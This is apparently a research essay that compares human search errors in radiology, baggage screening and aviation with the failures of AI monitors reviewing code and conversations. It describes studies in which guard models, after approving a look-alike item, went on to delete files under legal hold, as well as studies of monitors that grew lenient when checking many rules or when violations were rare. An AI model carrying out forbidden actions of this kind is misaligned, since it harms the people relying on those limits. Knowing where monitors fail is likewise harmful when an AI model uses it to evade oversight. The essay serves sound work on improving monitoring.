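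Finding one target may also bias people towards looking for more of the same. In a simulated baggage check with nearly 100 possible targets, people missed fewer second targets when the two shared a colour or a category, such as a gun and bullets, and the fewest when the two were identical. This supports the idea, but finding the first target still made people somewhat more likely to miss an identical second one, so the bias cannot be the whole explanation.

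The remaining explanation is that a found target uses up attention and working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. When researchers removed the first target from the screen as soon as it was found, people missed fewer second targets. People were also more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reached it 200 to 500 milliseconds after the first. Clutter around a second target made it harder to find, but similar clutter around a single target made no difference. This is the best-supported explanation, but Adamo and colleagues point out that it does not explain why a target keeps using memory after it is found. They suggest that people keep it in mind as a template for what to look for next, which would also explain why similar targets are easier to find. This theory was largely untested when they proposed it in 2021.

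Remedies based on more thorough searching have worked poorly. Neither written nor spoken checklists solved the problem, and computer marks on suspicious areas made no difference in one study. Contrast dye, which makes some areas stand out, increased misses, perhaps because it drew attention away from the rest of the image. Removing the first target once it is found helps with letters on a screen but may work less well on X-rays. People searching the letter displays never looked at about half of the targets they missed, whereas radiologists usually looked at the missed abnormality but failed to recognise it.

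### Code with one flaw or nine

An AI monitor that reviews code may also have to find several faults in one file. In *Beyond Single Bugs*, Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models find every fault or stop after the most obvious one. They took code files from GitHub in four programming languages, each 7,500 to 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. They used a model, Qwen2.5-32B, to rewrite the files to contain one, three, five or nine security flaws, each from a different category in a public list of 25 common weaknesses. Five models then received the files, definitions of all 25 categories and an instruction to identify every flaw.

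The table gives the recall of Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest of the five overall.

| Language | 1 flaw | 3 flaws | 5 flaws | 9 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 94.4% | 62.2% | 54.3% | 46.4% |
| C++ | 82.2% | 43.8% | 36.9% | 44.9% |
| JavaScript | 93.0% | 60.8% | 50.3% | 43.2% |
| Python | 51.1% | 40.1% | 50.6% | 59.4% |

Other models lost even more on C. GPT-4o mini, for example, fell from 90% to 30%. The files were all of similar length, so models' difficulty with long inputs does not explain the drop.

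Llama's number of correct reports kept growing as the number of flaws increased, although Pushkar and colleagues describe the models as "giving up" after a few finds. In C, Llama found on average 0.9 flaws out of one, 1.9 out of three, 2.7 out of five and 4.2 out of nine. It could not have averaged 4.2 if it had always stopped after its first or second find.

The Python results are even harder to square with the idea that the models give up. Llama's recall dipped at three flaws, then rose to its highest value at nine. Both Qwen models and GPT-4o mini showed a similar dip and recovery. The fifth model, Mistral, has the same figures for Python as for C, which suggests a copying mistake. Pushkar and colleagues suggest that the models may report Python flaws more readily when a file contains many. If so, the extra flaws loosened the models' criterion for reporting, whereas the radiologists' criterion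 became stricter in the later studies.

### What would match the nodule experiment

The benchmark does not hold one flaw fixed while adding others, so it has the same weakness as the bone films. Qwen first listed which kinds of flaw would suit each file. A file with nine kinds may have to include some that fit the code less naturally or are harder to recognise, and these would lower recall even if the flaws had no effect on each other.

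A bigger problem is that Qwen may not have added all the flaws. Pushkar and colleagues treat the list of flaws it was supposed to add as the correct answers, and they report no check that it added them. A model adding nine flaws to a long file at once seems more likely to leave some out than a model adding one. If Qwen added only half of them, even a perfect reviewer would score 50%. The fall from 94% to 46% in C could therefore partly reflect Qwen's failure to add flaws.

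We also can't tell whether the models became less able to find flaws or more cautious about reporting them. In most conditions, at least 99% of the categories they reported were ones that Qwen was meant to add. That is surprisingly high, because code from GitHub has flaws of its own, and reporting one of those should have counted as a false alarm. The scoring may have left such reports out. Without a usable false-alarm rate, we can't calculate d' or c, the measures that would separate ability from caution.

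An experiment closer to Berbaum's would start with a file containing one flaw and a working attack that proves the flaw is real. Researchers would then add a second proven flaw elsewhere in a copy of the file, leaving the first untouched. The monitor would review both versions in fresh contexts and be scored only on the first flaw. Researchers would measure its false-alarm rate on copies with that flaw repaired, and could use its confidence scores to plot an ROC curve.

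Researchers could use the same files to test the remedy that worked with letters. After the monitor reported one flaw, they would repair it and ask for another review. They would need to compare this with a second review of the unrepaired file, because models can find different things each time they run. If the monitor found more of the remaining flaws after the repair, the reported flaw had probably been making them harder to find.

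Most of the models Pushkar and colleagues tested date from 2024, and there seems to be no published repeat with current ones. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) includes newer models, but it varies what the prompt says about the number of errors rather than keeping one error fixed and adding others around it. When GPT-5.4 was not told how many errors to expect, its score for reporting the right number was 0.58 out of 1. When it was told, that score rose to 0.99, but its score for identifying the actual errors stayed at 0.20. People who expect another target search for longer, whereas GPT-5.4 seems to have adjusted the length of its list without getting better at finding errors.

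### Fifty-seven rules at once

A monitor may also have to check a single response against many rules. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, tested six models as monitors on 500 exchanges between users and AI models. The monitors checked the exchanges against 57 short rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. They checked each rule both on its own and as part of the full list.

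Seeing the full list significantly changed the verdicts on 65 to 79% of the rules, depending on the monitor, almost always towards leniency. In one exchange, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI model gave typical doses and said it would probably try it. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this broke the rule against regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw all 57 rules.

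Liao and colleagues call a monitor inconsistent on an exchange if its overall verdict differs from the strictest verdict it gives when judging the rules separately. The inconsistency rate rose from roughly 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. The overall verdict almost always matched the verdicts on individual rules in the same answer, so the monitors were combining those verdicts correctly. Random variation between runs does not explain the rise, because disagreement between repeated runs stayed low as the list of rules grew, and taking the median verdict of five runs gave similar inconsistency rates.

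But inconsistency does not show which verdict is wrong. Suppose a monitor given one rule at a time wrongly flags 2% of harmless exchanges under each rule, and these mistakes are independent. It would wrongly flag about 4% of them under at least one of two rules, and 68% under at least one of 57. If giving it the full list prevented these mistakes, Liao's measure would count the improvement as inconsistency. Some of the largest shifts were on rules such as "Be creative" and "Be warm", which a monitor could easily apply too strictly when given no other rules. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the rules have no agreed correct verdicts.

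Leniency matters more for rules that are meant to be absolute. All six monitors were less likely to find a violation of the rule against pursuing objectives other than the ones given when they saw the full list of rules. In another example, a user who had been drinking asked whether she should drive instead of her husband, who was drunker, and the AI model told her to. When GPT-OSS-120B saw only the rule against encouraging illegal behaviour, it judged that the advice broke the rule, which seems right. When it saw the full list, it concluded that the advice encouraged "safe behavior".

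This differs from satisfaction of search because the monitor can miss a violation without first finding another. In the melatonin case it found none. A closer human parallel is the halo effect, in which an overall impression of someone influences ratings of their separate qualities. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites that effect as a reason for having AI monitors judge each criterion separately.

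Judging several criteria together can make a monitor stricter as well as more lenient. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a model's verdicts on medical conversations when it judged the criteria one at a time and all together. Qwen3-32B's verdicts matched on 89% of individual criteria, but they matched on every criterion in only 36% of conversations. In an example from another test, Qwen3-14B raised one score from 3 to 4 and lowered another from 3 to 2 when it judged the criteria together. Yu and colleagues also looked at which earlier text the model drew on as it wrote, and found that its analysis of the second criterion drew noticeably on what it had just written about the first. This is one way an early judgment could influence a later one.

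### Judging one rule at a time

The simplest way to keep rules from influencing each other is to give the monitor one rule at a time. This takes 57 reviews instead of one, so Liao and colleagues tried to get the same verdicts from a single review. They compared a plain request, a request that encouraged the monitor to consider every rule, and a request that required a written verdict on each rule. The table gives the inconsistency rates.

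| Monitor | Plain request | Encouraged to check each rule | Required to write each verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-32B | 75% | 72% | 66% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 72% | 66% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63% | 51% | 47% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 44% | 38% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 41% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59% | 58% | 62% |

Requiring a verdict on each rule helped three monitors, made two worse and made no difference for Gemma. Like the radiologists' checklists, this requirement makes a reviewer go through every item but doesn't ensure that the reviewer judges each one carefully.

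Training worked better for Gemma. Liao and colleagues rewarded it when its overall verdict matched the verdicts it gave when checking one rule at a time, and its inconsistency rate on new exchanges fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. It changed only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, so it had not become more consistent simply by lowering its standards. It also reasoned at greater length about the full list. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, also became more consistent, but by finding a violation in almost every exchange, which would make it useless as a monitor. Yu and colleagues trained models in a similar way and greatly improved their consistency on most tests. On the medical conversations, however, the models' agreement with GPT-4.1, the reference model, changed little and sometimes fell.

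Rewriting the rules also helped. Liao and colleagues had Gemma revise the list to make it less ambiguous, then tested the two most promising versions. Both added rules stating which other rules took priority. With these versions, Gemma went from inconsistent to consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of all exchanges, and from consistent to inconsistent on about 4%. Stating priorities does not reliably help, though. When the researchers restored the ranking in OpenAI's original document, three monitors became more consistent and two became less consistent.

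All these methods treat the one-at-a-time verdict as the target, so it matters whether that verdict is more accurate. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that it was, based on 3,486 judgments about whether a response met a particular requirement. But the way the researchers selected cases favours this result. Four models first judged whole checklists, and the researchers discarded every requirement on which all four agreed. That removed many of the cases on which checklist judging was likely to be right. Models then reconsidered the disputed requirements individually to help produce the reference answers, which may also have favoured one-at-a-time judging. People who checked 160 of these answers agreed with 85% of them. The earlier finding that monitors check clinical notes better when asked about one missing fact at a time also suggests that one-at-a-time verdicts are more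 accurate.

Reviewing each rule separately may catch more violations, but each additional check adds false alarms. An operator could review separately only the rules where a miss would do the most harm, and judge the rest together. At the 2% error rate assumed above, checking five rules separately would wrongly flag about 10% of harmless exchanges, compared with 68% for all 57.

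## Rare targets: why screeners miss what seldom appears

A reviewer may overlook a fault after finding another in the same file, or after a long run of files with nothing wrong. In North American breast screening, only three or four women in every 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when they are this rare than when they are common, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

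### Simulated luggage and real mammograms

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, one of the researchers behind the gorilla study, showed with Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searched simulated X-rays of luggage. Chen and Howe (2016) recount in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that rarity alone has raised miss rates from 10% to 30 or 40% in such experiments.

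Some of the extra misses are slips. When nearly every bag is harmless, people get used to answering "absent" and may do so too quickly. Letting people correct their last answer eliminated the extra misses in easy searches, but Chen and Howe note that this did not work in harder searches.

Laboratory volunteers have little at stake, so Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at work. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms with fictitious names to a hospital's normal screening, 50 with cancer and 50 without. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Each mammogram went to one of 14 radiologists, and none reported recognising a test case. Six of them later read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer.

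The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. The 15 cancers that their colleagues had missed in the clinic were visible, since all six laboratory readers found seven of them and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The false-positive rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Together, these rates give a c of about 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were more reluctant to report cancer when it was rare. Their d' was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.37 compared with 1.79, but these are rough figures from 50 cases of each kind, pooled across readers.

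The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because radiologists should try harder when they believe the patients are real. But the radiologists could also have been more willing to report cancer in the laboratory because a false alarm there does not send a healthy woman for more tests.

### Radiologists who showed little or no effect

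In *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016) changed only what they told people about how common abnormalities were. Thirteen trainee radiologists watched the same ten short videos of the inside of the bowel three times. Five of the videos showed a polyp, but the trainees were told that the videos came from groups in which 20%, 50% or 80% of cases were abnormal. They identified 71% of the polyps when they expected 20%, 86% when they expected 50% and 75% when they expected 80%. Most other measures hardly changed, and two difficult videos probably produced most of the difference in detection. Fanshawe and colleagues concluded that expectations had no large effect, though even the lowest prevalence they tested, 20%, was far above the rate in cancer screening.

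In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest films twice and were told a different number of abnormal films each time. Their accuracy, measured with ROC curves, did not change significantly. Evans and colleagues describe a laboratory study by David Gur's group with the same result. However, the area under an ROC curve can stay the same while radiologists become less willing to call a case abnormal and miss more cancers. When Gur's group reanalysed its data, it found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, as they would if the radiologists' criterion for calling a case abnormal had moved.

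*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* is stronger evidence against the effect because it counted misses directly. Neither radiologists nor novices missed rare lesions more often than common ones. The suggested explanation is that the task was too easy, since people made few errors overall.

Feedback on people's performance also seems to matter. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices looked for a type of immature blood cell, and both groups adjusted their criterion to its prevalence only when they received feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, and the shift was larger when people received feedback after every item. Sensitivity did not change reliably, and experts were no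 less susceptible than novices. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, because the smallest studies reported the largest effects, which suggests that some small studies with weaker results went unpublished.

People may learn how rare targets are from feedback that repeatedly confirms "absent" was correct. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes become more willing, not less, to count doubtful items as targets. Radiologists seldom learn immediately whether a normal report was right, so Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how much rarity increases misses in practice.

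A stricter criterion may not explain all the extra misses. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that people look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes instead that people's thoughts drift from the task. Either would produce perceptual errors.

### The criterion that makes the fewest errors

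Missing most rare targets can be the best policy for an observer who only wants to make as few errors as possible. Such an observer should answer yes whenever a target is more likely than not. If a share p of items have targets, the odds of a target before looking are p/(1 − p). In the standard model, evidence at a distance c above the neutral point multiplies those odds by e^(d' × c). The cut-off belongs where the resulting odds are even, which gives:

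c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'

When half the items are faulty, c is 0, and the reviewer with a d' of 2.56 from the earlier example catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 10% of the sound items. If only one item in 1,000 is faulty, c rises to 6.91/2.56, or about 2.7, and the reviewer catches only about 8% of the faults.

In a million items, this reviewer would make about 957 errors, nearly all of them misses. Keeping c at 0 would produce about 100,000 errors, nearly all of them false alarms, while never reporting anything would produce exactly 1,000. The strict criterion therefore does what it is supposed to do, but barely better than a reviewer who is asleep. The mistake is to count a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary follow-up test. When the two errors have different costs, the formula becomes:

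c = ln[(1 − p)/p × cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss] / d'

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, c falls to about 0.9. The reviewer then misses about 35% of the faults and flags about 1.5% of the sound items.

The radiologists in the mammogram study used a much less strict criterion than the one that would have minimised errors. With a d' of 1.37 and cancer in 1% of cases, minimising errors would have meant missing more than 99% of the cancers. The criterion they used with patients would make sense if they considered a miss about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, but the one they used in the laboratory implies that they considered it less than twice as bad. Perhaps they weighed the errors differently when no patient was involved, or perhaps people adjust to prevalence much less than the formula requires.

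### Why most alarms are false

A more lenient criterion catches more rare faults, but somebody has to check the extra alarms. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, which is better than the reviewer in the example. If one case in 1,000 is a violation, 100,000 cases contain 100 violations. The monitor flags 90 of them, along with 999 harmless cases, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. For half of its alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag fewer than one harmless case in 1,000 while catching 90% of the violations.

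The same monitor would look much better in a test with equal numbers of violations and harmless cases, where about 99% of its alarms would be real. Medicine has long had this problem. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Clinical Impact of 939 Chest Radiographs* repeats an example from Harold Kundel, in which 83% of a diagnostic test's positive results are correct when 5% of people have the disease, but only 4.5% are correct when 0.05% have it.

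People who check alarms may become sceptical of them. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) suggests that this happened to American judges, whose detention decisions hardly changed when they received risk scores for defendants. If only 8% of alarms are real, the people checking them are also searching for rare targets, and the prevalence effect could lead them to dismiss some of the real ones.

### Telling a monitor that faults are rare

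An AI monitor that judges each case in a fresh call does not remember earlier ones, so a thousand harmless transcripts cannot change its next verdict. Rarity could still influence a monitor if its instructions include a base rate, if earlier approvals remain in its context, or if its training data contained few violations.

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) tested how stating a base rate affects individual judgments by asking four models how likely code changes were to fail a set of tests. Telling the models that 10% of changes fail, instead of 50%, lowered the average risk they reported by 9 to 24 percentage points. Some drop is correct, because the lower base rate divides the odds of failure by nine, so a change's risk should go from 90% to 50%, for example. The published averages do not show whether the models adjusted by the right amount or missed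 more faulty code as a result.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) told six families of models how common human-written and AI-written texts were, then asked them to judge which kind each German text was. The study compared how much the models adjusted their judgments to the stated rates with the correct adjustment. Base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, adjusted too little, while most of the finished assistants adjusted too much. A monitor built on such an assistant might therefore become more reluctant to report violations than their rarity justifies. However, the models were poor at this task, so they may have relied on the stated rate more than they would in a task they do well.

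Other evidence suggests a weaker influence. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested two models that chose studies for literature reviews. Telling the models the true share of relevant studies had a small effect in no consistent direction when they judged studies one at a time, and no effect when they judged several together. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that most AI monitors kept the same safety verdict in a large majority of cases whatever information the researchers added. No one seems to have told a safety monitor that violations were as rare as one in 1,000, measured both its misses and its false alarms, and published the results.

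An operator worried about misses could say in the instructions how bad they are, but this worked badly for Kudum and colleagues. They told the models that approving a faulty change was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, so the models should reject any change with at least a 9.1% risk of being faulty. They then scored the decisions the same way, with a penalty of 10 for approving a faulty change and 1 for rejecting a good one. The test set contained one faulty and one good change for each problem, so rejecting everything gave a penalty of exactly 1 per problem.

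| Model | Fall in reported risk at a stated 10% failure rate | Cost of the model's own decisions | Cost when code applied the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 points | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 24 points | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 9 points | 2.48 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 points | 3.74 | 1.08 |

All four models did worse than they would have by rejecting everything, partly because the instruction about costs changed the risks they reported for the same code. The changes averaged 14 to 17 points, but much of that was ordinary variation between runs, which could account for all of DeepSeek's change.

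The last column shows the result of applying the 9.1% threshold in software to the risks the models had reported when misses and false alarms were treated as equally bad. Losses fell, but mainly because this approved at most 2.25% of the changes. Leaving the severity of each error out of the prompt keeps it from distorting the risk estimate, but it doesn't make a weak monitor useful when misses are severe.

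### Earlier approvals and training data

Some monitors judge a series of cases in one conversation, so their earlier verdicts remain in the context. In *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as guards, small models on a user's device that decide whether to carry out requests from a larger model elsewhere. In one task, the guard had to delete old files but keep any under a legal hold.

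Each guard worked through ten items, the seventh of which it had to protect. The researchers changed only the third item, which was either an ordinary file or a look-alike. The look-alike had also been under a legal hold, but the hold had been lifted, so deleting it was correct. The table shows how often some of the guards wrongly acted on the seventh item in this and two similar tasks.

| Guard | After an ordinary item | After a look-alike |
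|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.5% | 52.9% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | 25.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 1.1% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0% | 0.3% |

The error rate rose in all 13 models, but the rise could be due to chance in two of them, including Seed-OSS-36B. The figures may also be somewhat high, because Tian and colleagues report each model at the settings that produced its largest effect.

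The guards seem to have copied their own earlier decision. When the researchers edited the history so that the guard had skipped the look-alike, it became more likely to skip the protected item too. The same edit to an ordinary item had about a fifth of the effect. Writing each item's status beside it removed at least 87% of the effect, and most guards that had to give a verdict before acting wrote that the protected item was "allowed". In two of the models, internal activity still distinguished the protected item from ordinary ones as well as before, so these are expectation errors.

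This is not quite the prevalence effect, in which people become stricter as targets become rarer. Both versions contained a run of approvals, and the result depended on whether one of them resembled the protected item. A single look-alike was enough, and three more added little. To test for a prevalence effect, researchers would have to vary the number of ordinary approvals before a violation, and there seems to be no published experiment that does this.

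Judging each case in a fresh context would remove the precedent. Tian and colleagues found that rechecking each approval this way helped, though it required an extra model call. They also trained 12 guards on the decisions of a model that was barely affected, using series that contained both look-alikes and protected items. All 12 then behaved safely in at least 99.9% of runs.

A fresh context cannot undo what a monitor has learned in training. If nearly all its training examples were harmless, it might have learned to answer "harmless" whenever it is unsure, much as people do when feedback keeps confirming that nothing is there. This is plausible, but researchers do not seem to have tested it directly by training otherwise identical AI monitors on different shares of violations and comparing their criteria. Laubrock shows only that a little training can change a model's judgments. Adding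 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training data improved its judgments of newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages the model then tended to rate human messages as more likely to be AI-written than messages an AI had produced.

### Planting known targets

For human screeners, the best-supported remedy is to make targets more common by planting some. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including a second searcher and forced delays, and only this one helped. People searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which held a target. The researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 bags among them, half with targets, and told people after each of these whether they were right. People then missed no more targets in the ordinary bags than they did when targets were common. But they also raised more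 false alarms, so their sensitivity (d') stayed about the same. Sensitivity did improve in later studies of professional baggage screeners and of specialists who look for cervical cancer. The benefit fades within a few dozen images.

Chen and Howe tried to make the effect last by planting targets throughout the task, which raised target prevalence from 4% to 44%. They compared this with having two people check every image, as Australian breast screening does, at the same total workload. With simulated tumours, planting targets raised both hits and false alarms and gave no convincing gain in sensitivity. They advised against a clinical trial.

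Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had more success with letters on a screen. They added 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which had a target. People found more of the real targets, and their false-alarm rate stayed below 2.2%. But the planted targets had to resemble the real ones. When people searched for both Ts and Os, planting mostly Ts did little to help them find the Os. Airports in many countries already project fictitious weapons into the X-rays of real bags, mainly to train screeners and check their performance. If Becker and colleagues are right, this may also help screeners find real weapons, as long as the fictitious ones look similar.

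Planting violations among an AI monitor's cases would not work in the same way. If the monitor judges each case in a fresh call, a planted violation cannot affect its verdict on the next one. An operator who wants the monitor to flag more cases can lower the score that triggers an alarm. Planted cases could still measure how many violations the monitor misses in normal use, as Evans and colleagues propose for radiologists. A monitor with a 90% hit rate would catch about 90 of 100 planted violations. If one case in 1,000 were a natural violation, collecting 100 of them would take about 100,000 cases, and somebody would have to find the ones the monitor missed.

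A planted violation might influence the later judgments of a monitor that keeps its earlier verdicts in context. The closest evidence comes from Tian's experiment, where editing the history to include a skipped look-alike made guards more likely to protect the next restricted item. But those guards may have just been copying a refusal, in which case they would also refuse similar items that were allowed. There seems to be no published test of whether planted violations make such a monitor better at telling violations from allowed items or only more likely to raise an alarm.

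## The pilots who mistook a taxiway for a runway

People come to expect a familiar place to look the way it usually does, and this can mislead them when something has changed. Just before midnight on 7 July 2017, Air Canada flight 759 from Toronto approached San Francisco International Airport with 140 people on board. The controller had cleared the crew to land on Runway 28R, the right-hand of two parallel runways, but they lined up with Taxiway C, further to the right, where four airliners were waiting to take off. Their Airbus A320 passed over the first at 100 feet above the ground and the second at 60 feet, then climbed away without anyone being hurt.

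### What the crew expected to see

The airport had closed the left-hand runway, 28L, for construction that night, and the crew had received this information twice, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Before leaving Toronto, the pilots reviewed the notices for their flight, one of which listed the runway as closed for nine hours from 11 p.m. Before the descent, the first officer obtained the airport's latest landing information, which also listed the runway as closed and its lights as out of service.

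The captain remembered seeing the notice. He said weeks later that he and the first officer had discussed it but placed little emphasis on it because they expected to land before the closure began. The first officer could not recall whether he had seen the notice. Neither pilot could recall whether he had noticed the closure in the landing information. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Crew Lack of Awareness Cited in SFO Taxiway Overflight Incident*, the NTSB partly blamed the notice's presentation, which did not make clear how important the closure was.

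The pilots did not have the closure of 28L in mind, so they expected two lit runways and planned to land on the right-hand one. Their experience supported this expectation. The captain had flown for 20,000 hours, had landed at San Francisco "lots of times" and had never seen 28L dark. The first officer had landed there two nights earlier, about 18 minutes before the airport closed 28L. On the night of the incident, the two lit surfaces were 28R and the taxiway. The pilots mistook 28R for 28L, as KQED's *NTSB Faults Air Canada Pilots for Last Year's Near Disaster at SFO* reports, and aimed to the right of it.

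Some of what the pilots saw fitted their expectation. The crew of a Boeing 737 that had landed four minutes earlier told investigators that the lights on Taxiway C "gave the impression that the surface could have been a runway". Other cues contradicted their expectation. Runways have white lights along the edges, whereas taxiways have blue lights along the edges and green ones down the centre (*Lighting should have alerted pilots of potential disaster*, Macau Daily Times, 2017). A flashing X, 20.5 feet wide, also stood at the start of the closed runway.

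At about 300 feet, the crew told the tower that they could see lights across the runway and asked it to confirm that they were cleared to land. "There's no one on runway two eight right but you," the controller replied. The reply was true, but it could not reveal the mistake, because the controller would have given the same answer if the aircraft had been lined up correctly.

Seconds later, the captain of the first aircraft on the taxiway asked over the radio, "Where is that guy going?" The crew of the second aircraft switched on their lights, which lit up part of the taxiway. By then the A320 was passing over the first aircraft, and about two seconds later its crew increased power. The first officer had called for a go-around (abandoning the landing) because he could not make sense of what he was seeing. The captain said he had begun one at the same moment. The controller ordered a go-around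 two seconds after that.

### Expectation bias in the cockpit

The NTSB named expectation bias as a contributing factor. It defines this as people who expect one situation being less likely to notice cues that the situation is different. Other contributing factors included fatigue, since it was about 3 a.m. in Toronto.

The pilots also lacked a check independent of what they saw. The instrument landing system (ILS) uses radio signals to show whether an aircraft is lined up with the runway. Their approach was the only one in the airline's A320 database that required pilots to enter a radio frequency by hand. The first officer missed that step, the captain did not check it, and neither noticed that the frequency was missing from their displays. On the second attempt, they entered it and landed on 28R. The 737 crew had also found the lights confusing, but they had followed navigation guidance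 all the way down.

The crew's question to the tower is good evidence of an expectation error. They had noticed the lights and found them odd, but still believed the lights were on the runway. But both pilots said they never saw the aircraft on the taxiway, which suggests they also made a perceptual error. Investigators could not compare these recollections with what the pilots said at the time, because the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the conversation before Air Canada realised how serious the incident was.

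Expectation can also stop people from looking for evidence that would correct them. In a similar incident at another airport, a captain mistook Taxiway M for Runway 27R. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, he believed he had already identified the runway, so he did not ask controllers to turn on its approach lights.

After the San Francisco incident, the NTSB recommended a system that warns pilots when they are not lined up with a runway. Such a warning would help only if the pilots trusted it over their own view of the lights. The NTSB also called for research into making closed runways easier to notice.

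### An aircraft on the runway in a simulator

Pilots can also look straight at the correct runway and miss an aircraft on it. A head-up display projects flight information onto a transparent panel so the pilot can read it while looking outside. Fischer, Haines and Price tested eight airline pilots in a Boeing 727 simulator (*Cognitive Issues in Head-Up Displays*, 1980). The pilots flew some approaches with a head-up display and others with conventional instruments. The simulated conditions included poor visibility, turbulence and sudden changes in wind.

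After many practice landings, an aircraft unexpectedly moved onto the runway. The pilots took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the head-up display, compared with 1.75 seconds without it. Two of the eight pilots never saw the aircraft when using the display. On average, the pilots still flew more accurately with the display than with conventional instruments, so the display would have scored better on a test of flying accuracy despite making them slower to notice the danger.

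This was mainly a failure of attention, much like the inattentional blindness of the radiologists who missed the gorilla. Expectation alone cannot explain why the pilots did worse with the display, because they presumably did not expect an aircraft on the runway when they used conventional instruments either.

One early theory was that head-up displays make pilots' eyes focus too close, which blurs the scene outside. Foyle, Dowell and Hooey (2001), in *Cognitive Tunneling in Head-Up Display (HUD) Superimposed Symbology*, point out that people had similar difficulty on ordinary screens, where the display and the scene were at the same distance. They also tested whether the display's position mattered. In a simple flight simulator, 32 young men had to follow a winding path on the ground while staying at 100 feet.

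When an altitude readout lay directly over the path, participants held their altitude better than without a readout but followed the path less accurately. The loss of accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08, two-sided). When the readout was at least 7.7 degrees from the path, they held their altitude better with no loss of accuracy on the path. Foyle and colleagues suggest that having to move their eyes reminded participants to divide their attention. However, the experiment measured how well participants did two expected tasks, not whether they noticed something unexpected.

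The evidence that head-up displays trap attention is suggestive but not conclusive. The original study had only eight pilots, and the two sets of instruments it compared differed in content as well as position. In *Issues and Knowledge Concerning the Use of Head-Up Displays in Air Transports*, Zuschlag and Hayashi (2003) concluded that the experiments were open to competing interpretations, but still advised designers to keep the middle of the display as clear as possible.

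The crew of flight 759 saw the lights but misjudged what they belonged to, so a clearer display would have helped them little. They needed to remember that runway 28L was closed, or to have the ILS show them that they were not lined up with their runway.

### When a prior should outweigh the evidence

Relying on expectation is often the right thing to do. Statisticians call what someone believes before seeing new evidence a prior. The best estimate of a quantity usually combines the prior with the new observation and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. If the errors in both follow a normal curve, the rule is:

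estimate = w × prior + (1 − w) × observation

w = (error of observation)² / [(error of prior)² + (error of observation)²]

Here "error" means the typical error, or standard deviation. Suppose the temperature at this time of year is usually within about 2 degrees of 10°C, and a thermometer with a typical error of 4 degrees reads 16°C. The weight on the prior, w, is 4²/(4² + 2²), or 0.8, so the best estimate is 11.2°C. If the thermometer's typical error were 1 degree, w would be 0.2 and the best estimate would be 14.8°C.

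The same rule makes the estimate less accurate if the prior is out of date. Suppose a warm front has raised the temperature to 16°C, but the person making the estimate doesn't know this. The table shows the typical error, in degrees, with and without the prior.

| Thermometer | Reading alone | With prior, usual weather | With prior, after the warm front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.9 |
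| Better | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

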